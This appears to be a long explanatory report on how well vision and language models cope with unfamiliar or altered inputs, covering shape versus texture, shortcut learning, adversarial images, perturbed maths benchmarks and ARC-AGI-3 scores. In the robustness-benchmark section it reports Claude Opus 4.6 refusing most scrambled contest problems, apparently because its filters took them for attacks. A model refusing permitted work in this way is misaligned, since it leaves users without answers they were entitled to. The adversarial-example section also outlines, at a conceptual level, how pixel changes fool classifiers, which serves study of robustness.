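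Most of the 31 models are now old, and only four people saw each kind and strength of distortion. The study uses the same human data as the 2021 work, so it refines that result but does not confirm it independently.

### Cats made of crosses

A picture of a cat made of little crosses is a good test of whether a vision system can use shape in an unfamiliar setting, because hardly any photo collection contains one. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University included this test in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026.

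dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a German news report, describes how they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and more than 200 networks. Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the picture with many small objects, which preserved the details but destroyed the usual outline. Whenever the silhouette was the only clue, the networks did worse than people.

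In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Models trained on images and text were generally more human-like, but lost this advantage when the test disrupted or isolated an object's overall shape. According to EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos*, no model fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition.

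"Chain mail" is a defensible description of a picture full of crosses. A person sees the crosses too, but guesses that the experimenter wants to hear "cat". Part of the gap between people and vision systems could therefore arise because they are answering different questions.

Another experiment suggests that this isn't the main reason. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2026, used images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People told to go by shape were right 87% of the time. Five of the best networks, which received no such instruction, named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Even if either answer counts as correct, the networks were right less often than people were about shape alone.

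In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes while keeping their local features. They concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to how the parts fit together.

### Would different training close the gap?

Some coverage of the *iScience* study, including Voss (2026) in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, called the gap structural, implying that more data or larger models won't close it. But Voss also gives standard training on large image collections as the leading explanation and lists new training data among the possible remedies. The failures of the 200 existing networks tested are evidence against the usual ways of building and training networks, but they can't settle the matter, because a different way might still work.

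In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues more narrowly that the preference for texture is built into convolutional networks that pass information in only one direction, and that more data won't remove it. These networks build up their representation from small patches of an image, so they would plausibly miss the overall shape. The argument doesn't cover networks with attention, however, and Kayyam acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether deep networks rely more on shape or texture.

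The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text can recognise real objects but struggle with simpler tasks such as identifying geometric shapes. One suggested reason is again the training data, because captions usually name the objects in a picture and seldom describe the size and position of its lines. A photograph captioned "my cat on the sofa" does little to teach a model exactly how a cat's outline curves.

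Different training has already helped networks with a related ability, judging three-dimensional shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks that had learned from sequences of views and information about how the viewpoint moved. These networks matched human accuracy in the experiments. The result weakens the argument that networks can't learn about shape, although judging an object's three-dimensional shape is a different task from naming a silhouette.

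Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and models could quickly categorise partly hidden objects. When much of the object was hidden, models trained on images and text did better than people, while the accuracy of most models trained only on images fell steeply. The visible parts may have had enough detail for the better models to identify the object.

Fur is a good clue that something is a cat, so training vision systems to ignore texture altogether would be a mistake. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures how well a model uses the arrangement of an image's parts, without assuming that a model that relies more on shape must rely less on texture. Models that scored higher on this measure also tended to be more robust to noise. The paper recommends designs that combine shape and texture, which could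 help when fog hides the details of a car or when a robot has to use a different camera.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

A network may rely on texture because that worked in training. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, if most of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a system can learn to recognise grass instead of cows.

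Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a more serious case from a 2019 study of medical images. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs, but it used chest tubes as a cue, which doctors had already inserted to treat many of the patients with this condition.

Such a model can look accurate. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, 90 of those also show a tube, and no healthy patient has a tube. A model that only looks for tubes is right about 990 images, or 99%. Now suppose a hospital uses it on 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 have a collapsed lung and none has had any treatment. With no tubes to find, the model calls everyone healthy. It misses all 100 collapsed lungs but is still right 90% of the time, a relative drop in accuracy of only about 9%.

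Testing the model at a second hospital won't reveal the problem if doctors there also take many of their X-rays after inserting the tube. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many popular tests of robustness have this flaw. In these tests, models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on the new data, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such tests misspecified because a model can pass them while using every correlation in its training data, including shortcuts.

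A better test would include new patients without tubes. The models that had learned the shortcut most thoroughly might score best on the original images and worst on the new ones. The researchers found that many image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of tests, showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher scores on the original images also had higher scores on the new ones. They also warn against averaging over datasets, because the average can hide the one test that a model fails.

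This is a problem for effective robustness, because its prediction is based on standard models. If those models all rely on the tube, the fitted line describes how well tube detectors do on new images, so a model with an effective robustness of zero might be using the same shortcut.

Shared shortcuts might also explain why so many networks fail on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues found that two different networks trained on the same images made more similar mistakes than two copies of one network trained on very different images.

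### Images made to deceive

The sticker that makes a checkout camera classify mangoes as potatoes is a visible adversarial example. Another common attack makes changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the network's score for the right answer, then changes every pixel in the direction that lowers it.

An attacker's changes to an image can be tiny because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose that, in a simplified network, a barely visible change to any one value raises or lowers the score for the right answer by 0.0001. Random changes to all the values mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.04. If the attacker instead chooses whether to raise or lower each value, the score can fall by about 15. A system can therefore tolerate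 a lot of random noise and still be easy to fool.

Geirhos and colleagues describe vulnerability to adversarial examples as one of the most striking shortcomings of convolutional networks compared with human vision. An attacker may not need access to the target system, because adversarial examples made for one model usually work on others too. This would make sense if the models have learned the same shortcuts.

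The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. This makes networks harder to fool with such images but doesn't make them robust in general. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks trained to different degrees of adversarial robustness. Networks with stronger training relied more on shape, as people do, but coped worse with random distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

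## Do language models still answer correctly when a familiar problem is altered?

The best language models of 2026 usually still answer correctly when a familiar problem is altered, even when someone scrambles the text of a difficult contest problem. Typing errors are an odd exception and can still lower their scores by several points. Many smaller models fail on changes that the best ones handle easily. The most famous evidence that models fail on altered problems dates from 2023 to 2025, and some of it no longer describes current models.

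### One sum, five changes

GSM8K is a public collection of school arithmetic problems. A typical one might read: "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. A tester could change it in several ways:

| Change | Altered text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "4 boxse of 6 pencils" | 19 |
| New name | "Tomasz buys 4 boxes" | 19 |
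| Irrelevant sentence | "Three of the pencils are shorter than the rest." | 19 |
| New numbers | 7 boxes of 8, with 9 given away | 47 |
| New rule | "Write the answer in base nine." | 21 |

The typing error, the new name and the irrelevant sentence don't change the correct answer. A model that subtracts the three short pencils and answers 16 is wrong because it used an irrelevant detail.

Changing the numbers in a problem whose answer is 19 pencils shows whether a model has only memorised that answer. But it can also make the arithmetic harder, so a wrong answer might only mean that the model multiplied incorrectly. Another change is to ask for the answer in base nine, where 19 is written 21, meaning two nines and one more. A model that still answers 19 has not converted the number, because base nine has no digit 9.

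### Failures from 2023 to 2025

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on 11 counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with a changed rule. For example, the models had to add numbers in unusual bases, work with a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They generally did better than chance but worse than under the usual rules, so some of their skill was evidently tied to the familiar versions.

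People might also do worse under strange rules. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in 2024 with puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" With the ordinary alphabet, the answer is ijl. When the researchers shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, people's scores stayed high, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in the new alphabet rather than with seeing the analogy, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it could write and run code.

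*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to create 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, though the strongest models lost very little. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, then a new reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 17.5%. For example, one problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

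Children make a similar mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age from the numbers. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so both pupils and models may learn to use every number they are given. The comparison is limited, since most adults would notice that the captain's age is unrelated to the number of animals.

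*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, made puzzles longer instead of changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their success rate fell to zero on large ones, even when the prompt included the method.

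Alex Lawsen wrote a reply that he later called a joke paper, but two of its objections were serious. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, so no model could have passed them. The longest Hanoi solutions were also far too long for the models to write out. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models could write one.

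The limit on length doesn't fully explain the low scores, because they had already collapsed at about ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. But even rare errors are likely to spoil a list that long. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will get the whole list right about 36% of the time, and at 99% per move it will almost never do so. The collapse is therefore good evidence that these models were unreliable at long, tedious procedures, and weaker evidence that they couldn't reason.

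### Scrambled contest problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, in 13 ways. None affects the numbers, the logic or the answer. One inserts "not not" before adjectives and numbers, and another swaps words for their opposites but defines each swap. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two different problems, or write the text along a snaking line through a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every change except the double "not".

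| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude refused most of the prompts with scrambled letters, so its result is misleading as a measure of whether it could have solved the problems. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attacks. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer.

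The open models handled changed words fairly well but did badly on changes that broke words into letters. Qwen3-30B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally through the grid, but 65% when it snaked vertically.

Some of these failures may come from a limit on output length, as with the Hanoi puzzles. Each model could write at most 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted an unfinished answer as wrong. A model that used most of its tokens to unscramble the text might have solved the problem with a higher limit.

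Golikov and colleagues call the changes trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule, but they didn't test any people. Separating two problems letter by letter is easy to understand but slow, and one copying mistake in a formula could make the answer wrong. Most people couldn't solve the original problems, so a fair comparison would need to test people who can.

A model can also fail on an unaltered problem because of what comes before it. When the researchers put several unrelated contest problems in one prompt, the open models did worse on the last one than when given it alone. The closed models were less affected. Philippe Laban's team found that models also do worse when one task is split across several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, this reduced the performance of recent models by 33%, compared with 39%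 for earlier ones.

### Why typing errors still matter

It would be natural to expect a model that can read whole sentences backwards to ignore a few typing errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found otherwise. They used GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense, and changed one letter in 10% of the words. They either replaced it with a neighbouring key or swapped it with the letter beside it. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests:

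| Model | No errors | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Filler words such as "um" and "you know" barely reduced the smaller models' accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the unaltered problems, 84.0% with fillers added, and 56.9% with letters swapped.

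The researchers attribute the difference to how text is split into tokens. A common word such as "pencils" may be a single token, while "pencisl" breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. The model directs much of its attention to these fragments. Adding "um" does not break up any of the other words.

The most direct test of this explanation provides only weak evidence. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 66.2% with ordinary words added to match the length. That two-point difference could easily be chance, and the model scored 68.2% with swapped letters, higher than with the added words. A larger analysis of 4,160 examples provides better evidence. It found that right answers were more likely to turn wrong when more words were broken, even after the researchers allowed for length.

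The two studies altered problems in different ways, which may explain why GPT-5.4's results look contradictory. The contest problems came with an exact rule for recovering every letter, whereas typing errors come with no rule and can destroy information. A reader can tell that "boxse" means "boxes", but if a slip turns 48 pencils into 84, nobody can recover the right answer. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. Any errors that altered digits changed the problem itself, so wrong answers to those problems aren't a sign of poor robustness.

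That can't explain why GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning on than off, since both versions faced the same errors. The reasoning may build on an early misreading. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, studied a similar problem by putting mistakes into the working instead of the question. In the pencil problem, for example, they might write "4 × 6 = 26" and let the model continue. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when given wrong arithmetic, but larger models lost much less. Size helped less with wrong unit conversions, which still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. Unnecessary extra steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

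In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of small changes on popular benchmarks. For each group of changes, they report the one that lowered scores the most, which is a stricter measure than an average. On six multiple-choice tests, changes to words, such as typing errors and odd spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Stray characters around the prompt lowered these two models' scores by less than 2 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by almost 22.

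The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they regard its score as a lower bound. More reasoning may well help on these tests, but GPT-5.4's results with typing errors show that we can't assume it will.

A small average drop can hide a lot of instability, because a model may lose some questions and gain others when the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues measure this with a brittleness score:

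brittleness = variance between wordings of the same question / total variance

Suppose a model answers ten questions in ten wordings each and is right 80% of the time. If it always gets the same eight questions right, its brittleness is 0. If it instead always gets six right, and gets each of the other four right in half of the wordings, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the part due to wording is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Brittleness is the share of the variance due to wording, so here it is 0.10 / 0.16, or about 63%.

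For the models in the study, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. This is an upper limit because each model answered each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a lead of one or two points on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Do models become stable once they master a task?

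Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that inconsistent answers are mostly a sign that a task is still too hard for the model. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six tests and asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, worked examples, temperature or stray characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

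Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the easiest test, which asks whether a film review is positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. High accuracy alone would produce less consistency. If a 96% accurate model made its mistakes at random, it would be right on all 24 versions of a question only about 38% of the time (0.96^24).

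Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models will largely become more robust as they improve overall. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this prediction on the contest problems. But Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, which also solved the ordinary versions well, lost around half of their accuracy when the text was scrambled. The paper's claim covers only light changes that preserve the meaning, so these failures don't directly contradict it. They do show that a model can score high on ordinary text and still do poorly on unusual text.

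The typing errors are a better test of the claim because they are small changes that real users make. GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate on clean text with reasoning on and off, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points in one case and 9.3 in the other. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Mastery therefore seems to help a good deal, but models that master a task equally well can still differ in stability.

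At 94% consistency, six film reviews in 100 still get a different verdict in at least one of the 24 versions. These changes hardly matter for film reviews, but they could if the model were sorting messages from hospital patients.

### Has the model seen the answer before?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, could explain some of the early failures. A model that has memorised the pencil problem will answer 19 whether Maya or Tomasz buys the pencils, but will be wrong when the numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* found that many models often scored higher on the original problems than on typical new versions. But the new numbers sometimes made the arithmetic harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

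The newer tests are less suited to detecting whether a model is recalling memorised answers. Golikov and colleagues kept the original numbers to separate trouble with the text from trouble with the arithmetic, and the answers to both contests are easy to find online. A model could therefore unscramble a problem, recognise it and recall the answer. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't rule this out, but a test using scrambled versions of unpublished problems would.

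Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that contamination had little influence on their results, since the models didn't favour the original wording over the 23 other versions. This is good evidence against word-for-word memory but weaker evidence against memory in general, because someone who has learned the answer to a quiz question will usually recognise the question when it is reworded.

The new results in mathematics can't have come from memorised answers, but they don't show how much memorisation contributes to the same systems' scores on old tests.

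### How long a published failure lasts

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, revisited 50 widely cited findings about language models, most of which described faults. They repeated each test on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, fitted a trend to the results, and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. For example, a finding that an irrelevant sentence lowered scores by 20 points would expire once the trend fell to 4 points.

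| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) |

The expired findings included failures to count the letters in a word and to do arithmetic in bases other than 10, one of the tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Those that had only weakened included the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that "B is A", and trouble with questions that require linking two facts.

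*Nature* reported the results in November 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises that report, the faults that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described the fault, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years. Queen and Zou's own figure, 15 months, is the time it took for most of the 50 findings to either expire or substantially weaken.

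The study is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. Its percentages may not apply to less famous findings, because developers have more reason to fix well-known faults. Newer models may also have learned from the published test prompts, in which case a retest with the same prompts would overstate the improvement. An "expired" verdict describes the trend over 20 models, so a particular model may still have the fault.

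A failure from 2023 or 2024 is evidence about the models of that time. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against the present tense, because a sentence like "large language models achieve 68%" turns one old result into a claim about models that nobody had tested. Slow publication makes this mistake easy to make. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an article from April 2026 that compared students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

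But 28 of the 50 findings hadn't expired, so it would be just as careless to assume that every old failure has gone. Old results can also stay relevant because people keep using old models. Recent models rarely invent academic references, but Maxim Topaz of Columbia University points out that invented references in scientific papers have become more common since 2023, probably because more researchers now use language models, including outdated ones.

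## Can AI systems master tasks unlike those they were trained on?

The best AI systems of September 2026 can master some unfamiliar tasks, at least in small artificial worlds with fixed rules. GPT-6 Astra worked out games that came without instructions, and usually needed fewer moves than a typical person who solved them. But its score depends heavily on how much of its reasoning the test software lets it keep, and outsiders don't know how many similar games it had practised. Great skill also doesn't guarantee this flexibility. One Go program plays far better than any person, but has lost to simple tricks that hardly ever occurred in its training games.

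### Skill and the practice behind it

Suppose two people can each type 60 words a minute, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after 500. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently, unless she had a head start from playing the piano.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a single task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with enough training data. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead. In a much simplified version of his formula, each task that a system masters adds

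generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

A task is difficult for an AI system if it differs greatly from anything the system has encountered. A system therefore does well if it masters such tasks after little practice.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a commercial language model. Chollet's practical solution was a set of puzzles that require little knowledge and are new to the test-taker. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

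Here is a tiny puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 2 2 0 5 0 | 2 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 7 0 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 3 3 3 |
| Test | 6 6 0 1 1 1 | ? |

Most people would conclude that the rule is to keep the longer bar and erase the shorter one, so the answer is 0 0 0 1 1 1. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each has its own rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles.

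ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In our example, a 9 at the end of the row might mean that we also have to mirror the result. The row 2 2 2 0 5 9 would then become 0 0 0 2 2 2. Each puzzle takes people about five minutes.

### Games without instructions

Both earlier tests present all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, called environments, in which the player has to find the information. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

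In a hypothetical game, one key moves a white square to the left. When the square touches a purple block, a wall disappears, and when it reaches a yellow ring, the level ends. The player has to discover all of this by experimenting. A later level might contain a second purple block that brings the wall back.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

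The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each completed level, it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the first-time players who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one. (With an even number of players, it takes the slower of the middle two.) A system that needs 20 actions when the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

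Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Suppose a system completes only the first three levels of a five-level game, matching the baseline on levels 1 and 3 but taking twice as many actions on level 2. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30%. Had it matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%, the most possible without completing level 4. The final score is the average over all games.

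### What people score

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for the 25 public games. All ten players completed one of them, but only 2 out of 14 completed another. Across the 342 attempts in the paper's table, people completed the whole game 145 times (42%).

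People don't score 100% either. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, so nearly half of them needed more. The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken, so someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses 75 points on that level, while someone who takes half as many gains at most 32. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

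The forum user momom2 objects that the metric guarantees high human scores, and calls the contrast between "100%" for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". The complaint about the comparison is fair, but the gap in March was still very large even with a human score of 48% instead of 100%.

### How fast the scores rose

The table shows the best-known results on the two newer tests. Claude Opus 5's scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra's come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

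| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best models now score well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2, which is about 60%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 55 private games that are harder than the public ones for both people and AI. Astra's 62.7% is therefore probably above what an average tester would score on the same games, though nobody has published an average human score for them.

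Some of the early failures may have been due more to how the games were presented than to an inability to learn. The models receive each picture as a grid of numbers. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. However, some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions weren't exact copies and may have been easier. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning.

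The foundation disagrees, because the same models could solve some games in the ordinary format once people had designed a suitable strategy for them. So perception wasn't an absolute barrier, though it may still have made the games much harder to work out without help.

### Two harnesses, two scores

On its launch day, Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

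The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but its hidden reasoning disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations when they no longer fit into the model's memory. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game again at every move, because the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. With features that addressed both problems switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

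The foundation now reports results from both harnesses. For Astra, it ran both with several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting makes almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" beats Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

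The adapter changes what Astra remembers and, by the foundation's definition, adds no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, which is therefore a poor description of the adapter. Human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, though the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

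The foundation argues that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, since it provides all the information needed to solve each game. This is a reasonable requirement for a system meant to handle anything. But if a person did badly at new games while suffering from amnesia, we wouldn't conclude that they can't learn new games.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Neither people nor models were told how the test scores them. But people had limited time and earned $5 for each game they solved, with nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they may have been less careful. Astra had no time limit for thinking before each move. Its lead therefore partly reflects how willing people are to try something and see what happens.

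ARC Prize regards the result as a major step towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Few real tasks are like these games, where the goal is fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A test of learning only works if the tasks are new to the learner. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 no longer meet this condition. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6. The prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test, so the model had evidently learned the code in training.

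This doesn't mean the model had seen the private puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the correct ones. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will be similar to at least one practice puzzle. In Chollet's formula, the model has gained skill through more experience, so its efficiency may not have improved at all. Such practice puzzles also helped the winners of the 2025 ARC competition, who reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model.

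For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to prevent this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Its early experiments suggest the precaution was necessary. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0.0%.

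The foundation leaves specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of a closed model. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Astra may have been trained on thousands of small grid games too. If so, it would have learned to pick up such games quickly, which is a real skill but much narrower than learning anything quickly.

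Human testers also had relevant experience before the test. Most had presumably played video games, and all had spent decades moving among solid objects. The games draw on that kind of knowledge, so treating humans and AI systems equally during the test doesn't ensure that they started with equal experience.

### What a solved game costs

Running Astra at high effort with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, plus the $5 bonus for each success. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, one solved game costs about $35. Astra cost roughly ten times as much, though the true ratio is probably somewhat lower because people would fail more often on the private games.

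The foundation also compares the price of using Astra with the cost of electricity equivalent to a tester's brain activity, about 0.067 cents per game, which is far less favorable to Astra. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, so we can't tell from these figures how much more energy it needs.

Costs on the older tests vary even more. The winning system in the 2025 competition cost only about $0.20 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to run, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

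### The right answer for another reason

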